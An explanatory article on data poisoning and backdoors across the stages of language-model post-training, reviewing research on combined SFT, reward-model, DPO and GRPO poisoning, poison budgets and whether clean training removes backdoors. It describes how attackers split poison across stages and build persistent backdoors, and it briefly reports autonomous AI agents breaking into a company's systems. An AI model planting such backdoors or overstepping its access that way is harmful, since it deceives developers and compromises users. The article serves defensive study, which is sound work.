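# Defences against data poisoning spread across the stages of language model post-training

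## What is a poisoning attack spread across post-training stages?

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model learns something its developer did not intend. Developers train large language models in steps, which gives an attacker several places to do this. Pretraining first teaches the model to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Post-training runs in successive stages, each on its own data, and the ordered sequence of stages with their data is called the pipeline. Sequential poisoning means poisoning the data of two or more stages of one pipeline.

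Most research on poisoning has looked at one stage at a time. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "lifecycle-aware" poisoning in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, for attacks that may target any data source in a model's life. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) later set out a formal threat model for post-training in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They found that poison that looks negligible at each stage can still produce a working attack in combination, and they called for defences designed for that setting.

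### The stages and who supplies their data

A post-training pipeline usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. The developer then uses preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. There are two main ways to use these pairs. The developer can train a separate reward model on them to score responses, then use a reinforcement learning method such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Alternatively, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model.

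People outside the developer have contributed to post-training data from the start. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for a reward-model set of 33,000. The PPO stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, so people outside the company wrote part of all three datasets.

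Current open pipelines have more stages and draw on far more suppliers. One example is Apertus 1.5, a model family from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The paper *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists about 3.7 million text examples for the SFT stage, most of them from named public datasets. After SFT come reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and then DPO. For the larger model's first round of DPO, 24 language models wrote the candidate responses and another model scored them, so no human labeller took part. One outside collection, Dolci, supplied prompts for both the preference stage and part of the SFT data.

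Amazon's Rufus-Air is an example of post-training that starts from somebody else's base model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages in series, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) that the previous one produced. The SFT stage used nine million examples from 17 public datasets, as their publishers distributed them. The last stage used a downloaded reward model, and Amazon commissioned no new human labels at any point. The publishers of several of the 17 datasets had themselves included text written by other companies' models, such as DeepSeek-R1.

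### What each stage optimises

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives that response to that prompt. SFT adjusts the model to make the example responses more probable. It minimises the average, over all examples, of

−log π(y | x)

The reward model assigns a score r(x, y). Let w be the preferred response of a pair and l the rejected one. Training minimises the average of

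−log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the label is right, so swapping w and l in a pair teaches the opposite lesson.

PPO then trains the language model against these scores. If it chased the score alone, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, written ρ here, which is normally the SFT model. PPO maximises the average, over prompts and over responses that the model itself generates, of

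r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can reach the same goal without a reward model. DPO minimises the average of

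−log σ( β · log( π(w | x) / ρ(w | x) ) − β · log( π(l | x) / ρ(l | x) ) )

This formula has no separate penalty term, but the reference model appears in both fractions and serves the same purpose. The formula compares how much more probable the preferred response has become, relative to the reference model, with how much more probable the rejected response has become.

Both methods, then, measure change from the previous stage's model. If an attacker has poisoned the SFT data, the poisoned SFT model becomes the standard from which the next stage must not stray too far. In a pipeline that runs SFT, DPO and PPO in turn, the DPO model takes over as the reference for PPO. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues makes the dependence exact. The best possible solution of the PPO objective is

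π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward reweights whatever the reference model already does. Suppose that, on some prompt, a poisoned SFT model gives an unwanted response nine times in ten and a clean one gives it once in ten thousand. If the reward model scores the unwanted response and the normal one equally, both models stay where they are. With β at 0.3, the value Sanderson and colleagues used for PPO, the clean model needs a reward advantage of about 2.8 for the unwanted response before the two become equally likely. The poisoned model reaches the same balance even when the reward model marks the unwanted response *down* by about 0.66. Real training runs stop short of this ideal solution, so the figures illustrate the direction of the effect and do not predict its size.

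The SFT model can also affect later stages because, in the standard recipe, it generates the response pairs that people compare, and because developers often build the reward model from its weights. A team that downloads a ready-made reward model, as Amazon did for Rufus-Air, avoids both influences but depends on the reward model's publisher instead.

### Backdoors, triggers and how to count them

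A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase or meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The remaining definitions use an invented case in which a developer fine-tunes a cooking assistant on 10,000 examples, 2,000 of them recipe requests. Someone who sells Larkfield mustard alters 20 of the recipe examples, adding "for a rainy evening" to the prompt and a spoonful of Larkfield mustard to the response. If the attack works, the assistant recommends the mustard when a user mentions a rainy evening and otherwise responds normally.

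The poison rate is the fraction of a stage's relevant examples that are poisoned. Here it is 20 out of 2,000, or 1%, although the poisoned examples make up only 0.2% of the whole dataset. To find the attack success rate (ASR), a tester adds the trigger to, say, 200 new recipe requests and counts how many answers contain the mustard. If 150 do, the ASR is 75%. The tester should also run the same requests without the trigger. If only two of those answers contain the mustard, the backdoor is nearly invisible in ordinary use, as the attacker wants.

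At the preference stage, the seller would include some pairs whose prompts contain the rainy-evening phrase, and would change their labels to mark the response containing the mustard as better.

Interpreting a poison rate requires knowing its denominator. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They counted SFT poison as a share of those 4,500, so their 2% rate means 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the stage's data. For preference data, they counted the share of pairs with flipped labels. The paper sometimes adds the two rates into a single budget, even though a percentage point represents a different number of examples at each stage.

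Their ASR is also limited because they only marked each answer to a harmful request as compliant or not. A vague "I'm here to help with that" counted the same as detailed instructions, so they also scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data and compared the scores with and without the trigger.

### One attacker or several

In the threat model of Sanderson and colleagues, the developer starts with a clean dataset at each stage, and an attacker may replace a limited fraction of it. The attacker can change only the data, not the training code or the computers. The developer follows a fixed procedure and does not react to the attack. Each attacker wants the final model to show the planted behaviour while still answering ordinary prompts normally.

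The threat model covers two situations. In the first, a single attacker poisons several stages with the same trigger. For example, the mustard seller might tamper with both the recipes and the preference labels. In the second, several attackers each poison one stage, with different triggers and aims, without knowing one another's data or budgets. A tester then has to try each trigger alone and all of them together, since one attack may strengthen, weaken or override another.

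Either situation could arise in pipelines like those above. The InstructGPT contractors supplied both demonstrations and rankings, so a dishonest one might have reached two stages. A publisher whose collection feeds several stages, like Dolci in Apertus, could also reach more than one. However, the Apertus team discarded Dolci's preference responses and labels and kept only the prompts, which would have removed any tampered label. Independent attackers are easier to imagine for Rufus-Air, which uses 17 public datasets and a reward model from another source.

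The usual assumptions about these attacks are met with scepticism by He and colleagues, who argue that developers of large models keep much of their data private, supervise its annotation and clean it, and that later training may dilute any remaining poison. Access is indeed the main hurdle. Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a pretraining corpus, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access to data that ordinary web users cannot reach, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out. The objection is strongest for a company that produces its own post-training data and much weaker for a team that downloads millions of examples and uses them as they are. Both open pipelines screened their SFT data for overlap with benchmark questions, but that kind of screening is designed to find leaked test items, not backdoors.

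Sanderson and colleagues leave out a common stage, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, with GRPO as their example. They regard it as essentially robust to preference poisoning because it uses no outside preference labels. That is fair for labels, but the rewards can still depend on outside data. The Apertus team, for example, took reference answers for mathematics and test cases for code from public datasets, and an attacker who altered those would change the reward.

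### Three defenders and what each can see

A defender's options depend on their access. The developer is best placed, having the data, the training settings and a checkpoint from every stage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call this white-box access and list its uses, including tracing behaviour back to training data and comparing weights. But a developer who uses public datasets sees the finished text and may know little about the people and models that produced it.

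A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has the weights and its own data. Amazon started from a base model, so it ran every post-training stage itself. A company that downloads a finished assistant and adds one more round of training is more exposed, because it inherits SFT and preference stages whose data it has never seen. It usually has no intermediate checkpoints either, so it cannot compare the model before and after each of those stages. According to Xu and colleagues, even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights without the data or code behind them. Apertus is an exception. Its makers published the SFT mixture, the preference pairs and a checkpoint for each main stage, so a downstream company can see almost as much as the developer.

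An outside auditor can examine only what the developer provides. That may be black-box access, which only lets the auditor send prompts and read answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors. In the auditing literature, white-box access often means access to weights and internal activations alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, documentation and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, and describes outsiders' access to training data as highly limited at present. Outside-the-box access is the important kind for sequential poisoning, because an auditor without it cannot examine the stages separately.

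*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives two examples of how much an auditor's access matters. In an earlier auditing game, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The second example is a real investigation, carried out after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

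## Why can checks on each stage miss a combined attack?

A per-stage check tests the security of one stage's data or result in isolation. A developer might find, for example, that clean preference training removes the effect of a small amount of SFT poison, and separately that a few wrong labels in the reward model's data do little damage. The developer might then conclude that small amounts of both are tolerable. Sanderson and colleagues tested that reasoning by poisoning the two stages separately and then together.

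They trained four open models: Meta's Llama-3 8B and the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The SFT set combined the 4,500 refusal examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. To poison a refusal example, the researchers added a fixed sentence to the request as the trigger and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer. The preference pairs came from the part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, in which people chose the less harmful of two responses. To poison a pair, the researchers added the same sentence to the prompt and swapped the labels.

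They then put 250 new harmful requests to each model, with and without the trigger. Straight after SFT, a poison rate of 2% gave an ASR above 90%, and the model still refused almost every request that lacked the trigger. The poison's later effect depended on the preference stage.

### SFT followed by DPO

After DPO on clean data, the backdoor no longer showed. On Qwen3 1.7B, the model with the most detailed results, the attack success rate was 0% even with an SFT poison rate of 4%.

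Poisoned preference data was far more effective on its own than poisoned SFT data. With clean SFT data, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.8% (232 of the 250 requests), and poisoning 2% gave 100%. But poisoning 0.5% of the SFT data and 1% of the preference pairs also gave 100%, and the ASR rose earlier in training than with 1.5% preference poisoning alone.

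At these rates, the combined effect is more than additive, since the SFT poison achieved nothing alone and 1% preference poison alone fell short of 100%. Sanderson and colleagues call the effect additive because more poison at either stage strengthens the attack.

A few poisoned SFT examples help the attack, perhaps because DPO uses the SFT model as its reference. A poisoned SFT model already tends to comply when the trigger is present. Clean preference pairs train the model to prefer harmless responses, and this preference evidently carries over to triggered prompts, although no clean pair contains the trigger. Swapped pairs train the model to treat the trigger as an exception. They only have to preserve the model's compliance if the SFT data is also poisoned, but have to create it if the SFT data is clean.

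### The budget in examples

The two poison rates have different denominators, so we need counts of examples to compare these attacks fairly. An SFT rate of 0.5% is about 22 refusals, or 0.09% of the whole SFT set. *CLHA* (2024), a paper on another alignment method, lists 42,537 training pairs in the part of HH-RLHF used for the preference data, so a preference rate of 1% is about 425 pairs. The table converts the published results for Qwen3 1.7B into approximate counts.

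| SFT poison rate | Preference poison rate | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Total | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 180 | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 90 | 213 | 303 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 22 | 425 | 447 | 100% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 0 | 638 | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 0 | 851 | 851 | 100% |

The split attack looks even better when poison is measured in examples instead of percentages, because it needed 30% fewer poisoned examples than the DPO-only attack and had a higher ASR. The 2% plus 0.5% attack used about a third fewer poisoned examples than the 0.5% plus 1% attack, though Sanderson and colleagues describe it as having the larger total budget and point out that it achieved less. Its lower ASR is therefore no evidence about the best way to divide a fixed number of poisoned examples.

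The pair counts may be slightly too high. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) kept only 35,908 pairs from this part of HH-RLHF after dropping those longer than 512 tokens. Sanderson and colleagues set the same maximum length for DPO. If they also dropped longer pairs, the preference counts fall by about 16%, but the order of the totals stays the same. The two kinds of example also differ in the effort they require, since writing a harmful answer takes an attacker more work than swapping a label and may require access to a different supplier.

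A defender also needs to know whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of SFT backdoors, cites work by Souly and colleagues, who found that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to compromise models of different sizes in pretraining, with a similar pattern in SFT. If this held for sequential poisoning, 22 examples could be as dangerous among the 3.7 million SFT examples of Apertus 1.5 (0.0006%) as in a smaller dataset.

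For PPO, however, Rando and Tramèr (2023) concluded in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that the poison rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts. They poisoned the same HH-RLHF data and found that two passes of PPO at a 3% poison rate gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the model was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. Sanderson and colleagues kept their datasets at one size, so their results cannot show whether rate or number matters more in a combined attack.

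A reviewer who manually checks 500 random SFT examples has about a 36% chance of seeing any of the 22 poisoned ones. If the reviewer checks 500 of the 4,500 refusals instead, the chance rises to about 93%, and a harmful answer among refusals is hard to overlook. The swapped preference labels are harder to recognise. A reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on clean data agreed with the human label on only 73% of test pairs, so a swapped label looks much like ordinary disagreement.

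### SFT followed by PPO

PPO was harder to poison. Clean PPO reduced the ASR of the SFT backdoor to nearly zero. With clean SFT data, the ASR also stayed near zero, even when 5% of the preference pairs, about 2,100, had swapped labels. But when Sanderson and colleagues combined that 5% with 2% SFT poison, the ASR rose sharply in the larger models. On Llama-3 8B, even 0.5% SFT poison made answers to prompts with the trigger clearly more harmful than answers to prompts without it, provided the reward model was also poisoned.

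Qwen3 1.7B was the exception. It showed no sign of the backdoor even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. (A caption attributes the paper's full grid of PPO results to this model, but the grid shows successful attacks, so it presumably belongs to one of the larger ones.)

Reward-model poison alone failed, probably because PPO can only reward answers that the model itself produces. In the previous section's illustrative figures, a clean SFT model complies with a triggered request once in 10,000 times and a poisoned one complies nine times in ten. With about 2,100 triggered prompts and one answer to each, the clean model has only about a one-in-five chance of giving even one compliant answer for PPO to reward, while the poisoned model gives about 1,900. DPO does not have this limit, because the poisoned pair contains the compliant answer and training makes it more probable even if the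 model would never have written it.

An earlier experiment found the same dependence between the stages. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data used for both SFT and the reward model. They wanted the final model to mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola, positively or negatively without a trigger. In each of three rounds, they had the model write 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward, instead of using PPO.

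The attack succeeded in every case where the SFT model already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers. With one exception, it succeeded only if the reward model preferred the poisoned answer to the original good one at least 82.8% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a clean reward model rank the poisoned model's answers, and it seldom chose one with the wanted mention until most of the answers contained it. They therefore suggest taking SFT data and reward-model data from different sources. That would stop an attacker who reaches both stages through one dataset, but it would not help if both sources got their data from the same supplier.

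Rando and Tramèr's results fit this pattern less well. They trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and needed a poison rate of about 5% for a backdoor to survive PPO. They had also poisoned the SFT data, so their main experiments were in effect a combined attack. However, they report in a footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect with clean SFT data at the same poison rate.

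The difference may come from how firmly the SFT model refuses. Sanderson and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of explicit refusals, whereas Rando and Tramèr used the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Clean PPO then made Rando and Tramèr's models considerably less harmful, which implies that their SFT models still gave a fair number of harmful answers that PPO could sample. If this explanation is right, poisoning only the reward model is more dangerous in a pipeline with weak safety training at the SFT stage.

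The Qwen3 1.7B result is also not enough to establish a general rule about model size. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference in robustness between their two models, and *POISONBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data, found that the effect of size varied between model families.

### How far the "single-attacker illusion" goes

Sanderson and colleagues call their main finding the "single-attacker illusion" because each attacker looks negligible when tested alone. The name fits the PPO pipeline well. In the larger models, two attacks that each had a success rate near zero on their own produced a working backdoor when combined.

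It fits the DPO pipeline less well, because 1.5% preference poison tested by itself produces an ASR of 92.8%, which is hardly negligible. In that pipeline, testing the SFT data separately is what misleads, because 22 examples that seem harmless after clean DPO can reduce the number of swapped labels that an attacker needs later.

In these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and which stage was poisoned, and they tested the model at the end of the pipeline. A developer who knew the trigger could have found the backdoor earlier by testing the model straight after SFT. In practice, the developer does not know the trigger, and ordinary tests show little sign of a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr found that a reward model trained on data that was 0.5% poisoned scored 74.5% on clean test pairs, slightly above the 73.1% of an unpoisoned one. With the trigger in the prompt, its accuracy dropped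 to 42.5%.

These results therefore undermine the argument that a given amount of poison is tolerable because it had no effect when the other stages were clean. A developer relying on a tolerance level also has to measure it with the other stages poisoned. This soon becomes expensive, since testing every combination of three clean or poisoned stages takes eight training runs at a single poison rate.

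### Three stages and two triggers

Sanderson and colleagues also ran SFT, DPO and PPO in sequence on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 5% poison in the reward model's data throughout. They reported the clean reward model's scores for these runs instead of the attack success rate (ASR). When the SFT data was poisoned but the DPO data was clean, the backdoor largely disappeared before PPO began, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. Poisoning the DPO data but not the SFT data produced a backdoor that lasted through PPO. Splitting the poison between SFT and DPO also produced a strong attack. Protecting the DPO data was therefore more effective against the backdoor in this pipeline than protecting the SFT data.

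The filtering effect of clean DPO also weakens the paper's claim that preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. The evidence is that the attack success rate rises when the preference data is poisoned too. But in those two-stage runs, the SFT model went straight into poisoned preference training, so there was no deactivated backdoor to reactivate. The three-stage pipeline did test reactivation, and the backdoor did not return. Other backdoors may be more durable, but these experiments do not show that they are.

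In all the runs described so far, one attacker used the same trigger at every poisoned stage. To simulate independent attackers, the researchers gave the SFT poison and the preference poison different triggers. They tested this on Llama-3 8B with 1% SFT poison, using 100 requests for each combination of triggers.

In the DPO pipeline, with 1% of the preference data poisoned, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Lower scores mean more harmful answers. Using both triggers gave almost the same result as the DPO trigger alone, so the later poison dominated. In the PPO pipeline, with 3% of the preference data poisoned, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the later trigger had hardly any.

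The strong combined effect in the main experiments therefore seems to depend on a shared trigger. Independent attackers would normally choose different triggers, and attacks with different triggers achieved almost nothing in the PPO pipeline, although the preference poison rate there was also below the 5% used in the main experiments. The greater danger comes from one attacker who reaches both stages, or from several who agree on a trigger, so it is important for defenders to know which suppliers contribute to more than one stage.

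### What the experiments leave open

The largest of the four models has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers updated all the weights during SFT and DPO, but for PPO they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. That choice could explain some of the difference between DPO and PPO. They do not mention repeating the training with different random seeds, which would help show how much of a gap like that between 92.8% and 100% is due to chance.

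The planted behaviour was also limited to compliance with harmful requests, and the test requests came from the same dataset as the refusal examples. A backdoor that slants product advice or adds a flaw to code might survive clean preference training more easily, because the model learns nothing about either from pairs about harmlessness.

All the single-trigger tests used one fixed sentence, but other work suggests that triggers need not be so specific. *GREAT* (2025) studies preference-training backdoors that also respond to triggers absent from the poisoned data, and *POISONBENCH* reports a similar effect. A tester who searches for one exact phrase could overestimate how much the backdoor depends on that wording.

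Finally, Sanderson and colleagues tested no defence, so their results do not show how much of the attack would get past a developer who filters the data or inspects the model between stages.

### Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards

Researchers use the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO then compares the answers within the group by calculating an advantage for each:

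Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of eight answers is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.38. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong answers less likely. In the basic version, every token (word or part of a word) in an answer is given that answer's advantage.

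Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments on the grounds that it has no preference labels to poison. That reason holds for RLVR, but GRPO can also work with a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* removed the critic, a separate model that PPO uses to estimate how much reward to expect, not the reward model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a reward model scoring the answers in GRPO, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing the model closer to human preferences. A pipeline that uses GRPO with a learned reward model has the same kind of preference data to protect as one that uses PPO.

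Attackers can also poison training that uses automatically checked rewards through its tasks. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, left the checking program untouched and added about 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000. These tasks linked the reward for a correct answer to compliance with a harmful request. Llama-3 8B complied with 11% of triggered harmful requests after training on clean mathematics tasks, and with 76% when the poisoned tasks were included. Across five models and three kinds of task, the attack success rate ranged from about 60% to 76%.

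The attack would have been easy to miss at its own stage. The reward rose during training much as it did with clean data, the model performed about as well on ordinary tasks, and its safety without the trigger hardly changed. The 200 tasks had a similar effect in training sets of different sizes, which is further evidence for tracking the number of poisoned examples as well as their percentage. The four defences the researchers tried reduced the ASR by only about 10% on average. However, the trigger was a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues admit is easier to detect than a short phrase.

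They poisoned only this stage. They say the attack works because a safety-trained model still gives harmful answers occasionally, and reinforcement learning finds and amplifies them. If so, an SFT backdoor that makes harmful answers common on triggered prompts should make the later attack easier, as it did with PPO. Neither they nor Sanderson and colleagues tested that combination.

Attackers can also get in when outsiders help to generate the answers. In decentralised GRPO, computers with different owners generate answers, share them and train on the whole collection. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) made one of four participants malicious, so that its answers earned the full reward but also contained something unwanted. Because GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, the honest participants' models learned the unwanted part along with the solution.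 An irrelevant phrase spread to nearly all of their answers within about 40 training steps, and planted code appeared in more than half of their programs. Sanderson and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model, which is reasonable for a company that uses its own machines but not for an open network of volunteers.

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first checks whether the current model could plausibly have written each token, which requires all participants to run the same model. The second uses a separate language model to judge each answer. Both stopped the irrelevant phrase and the planted code. The first let through false arithmetic, probably because the model might make the same mistake itself. Under the second, the false arithmetic spread for about 50 steps and then faded. Neither defence stopped a participant who submitted correct but needlessly long answers,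 and in a separate test the judge rejected about a quarter of the good, honest solutions.

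## Does clean training at a later stage remove the poison?

The simplest defence against an untrusted stage is to follow it with a trusted one. For example, a team that downloads its SFT data could collect its own preference data and hope that training on it undoes any harm from the SFT stage. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean DPO suppressed the SFT backdoor, and a poisoned reward model could not revive it afterwards. Evidence from other studies conflicts. About a hundred clean examples sharply weakened one backdoor, but others remained almost intact after several rounds of clean training.

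### Backdoors that clean training removed

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor that makes the model answer in German instead of English, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 10,000 examples, of which 90 or 180 were poisoned. They then continued fine-tuning on clean examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. The German questions stand in for harmful requests and the English answers for refusals. About 100 of these clean examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 30%, though not to zero.

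The same treatment worked better on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose pretraining data had contained the poison. Training on 2,000 clean examples brought its ASR close to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained it on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

Clean data unrelated to the planted behaviour weakened it much more slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining without poison, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal drop took more steps than the last. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, they planted a backdoor for harmful compliance at the start of fine-tuning, then trained the model on harmless instructions. The ASR came close to zero only after about 100,000 of them.

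The order of the data mattered too. Twenty poisoned examples produced a working backdoor when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end, after the clean ones. The clean examples that followed the early poison did not completely remove the backdoor. The researchers have no good explanation, but suspect that clean fine-tuning changes the weights in a way that makes the poison harder to learn. If so, a clean early stage means a later attack needs somewhat more poisoned examples, though 100 at the end were still very effective. A caption in the same paper describes poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective, so the early poison can't have left much behind in most runs.

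### Backdoors that survived

Two 2024 studies that Souly and colleagues summarise found more durable backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for instance by adding vulnerabilities to code. The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in hidden text before answering. SFT was the most effective countermeasure, especially on smaller models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then put them through SFT and DPO. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived both stages, but one that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

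Recent papers on removal methods usually include fine-tuning on clean data alone as a baseline, and it often does badly. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, planted backdoors in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using a sentiment classification task, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The average attack success rate (ASR) afterwards was still 41% for Mistral and about 90% for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, fine-tuned a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B on refusals of harmful requests. The ASR fell from 78–93% to 24–88%, depending on the trigger.

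None of these backdoors was designed to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who designs one that is. Each step of clean training moves the weights in a direction that improves the clean task. This tends to preserve a backdoor that depends on moving the weights in a similar direction and to erase one that depends on a different direction. The researchers therefore built a backdoor that depends on weight changes similar to those of clean training. They tested it against a user who fine-tunes first on clean data for the task the attacker targeted, and then on tasks from unrelated fields.

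They report that over 99% of the backdoor's effect persisted in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, whereas existing backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of further training. Techniques that stop a model from forgetting old tasks, such as mixing in earlier training data, made the backdoor last longer. But this attacker trains the model and publishes it. A supplier who can only add examples to someone else's dataset, as in the threat model of Sanderson and colleagues, has less control, so the 99% figure probably overstates the danger from data poisoning alone. It applies more directly to a company that downloads a finished assistant and trains it further.

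### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because clean datasets differ in how much of the model's behaviour they correct. SFT minimises −log π(y | x), which is already close to zero when the model assigns the example response a high probability. A backdoored model behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so clean examples of good behaviour hardly change it. The model that Iwahana and colleagues trained on extra refusals was already refusing 95% to 98% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Clean recipes would fail to remove the mustard seller's backdoor for the same reason, because the assistant already omits the mustard unless somebody mentions a rainy evening.

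The German questions were different because a user who writes in German normally gets a German answer. Every clean example therefore pushed the model away from the planted behaviour it would otherwise have shown.

This account may also explain why clean DPO did so well for Sanderson and colleagues. When DPO begins, the model in training and the reference model are identical. Both logarithms in the formula are therefore zero, and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69, even if the model already prefers the right response. Each clean pair thus updates the model at first, whereas an SFT example the model has already mastered does not. Nobody seems to have isolated this effect, and the large size of the clean preference set may also have contributed.

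Whether clean training removes a planted behaviour depends partly on how much the clean data overlaps with that behaviour. Safety training data contains many harmful requests and no gibberish, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the gibberish backdoor survived while the harmful one mostly didn't. A defender cannot choose overlapping data for a behaviour that nobody has discovered.

There is less evidence on model size, and most of it comes from *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors were more persistent in larger models. GPT-3.5-turbo looks like a counterexample, but Souly and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely changes only a small number of weights, which may make the backdoor easy to remove. Size also can't be the only factor, because clean fine-tuning on Mistral reduced the ASR of a one-word trigger to 1.6% but left that of a paragraph-long trigger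 at 100% on the same task.

### Safe behaviour with a different history

Even when clean training brings the ASR to zero, the model may still differ from one never trained on the poison. It may have a dormant backdoor, which no longer shows in behaviour but can be revived by later training. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for something like dormancy.

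The researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes. One version received only safety training, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The other first trained on harmful answers to the same requests, then received identical safety training. Both versions refused almost all requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers then trained both on the harmful answers and measured the ASR. Since there was no trigger, ASR here means the share of all HarmBench requests that the model complied with.

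| Model size | History | ASR before re-exposure | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Direct safety training | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.5B | Earlier harmful training | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4B | Direct safety training | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| 4B | Earlier harmful training | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7B | Direct safety training | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| 7B | Earlier harmful training | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

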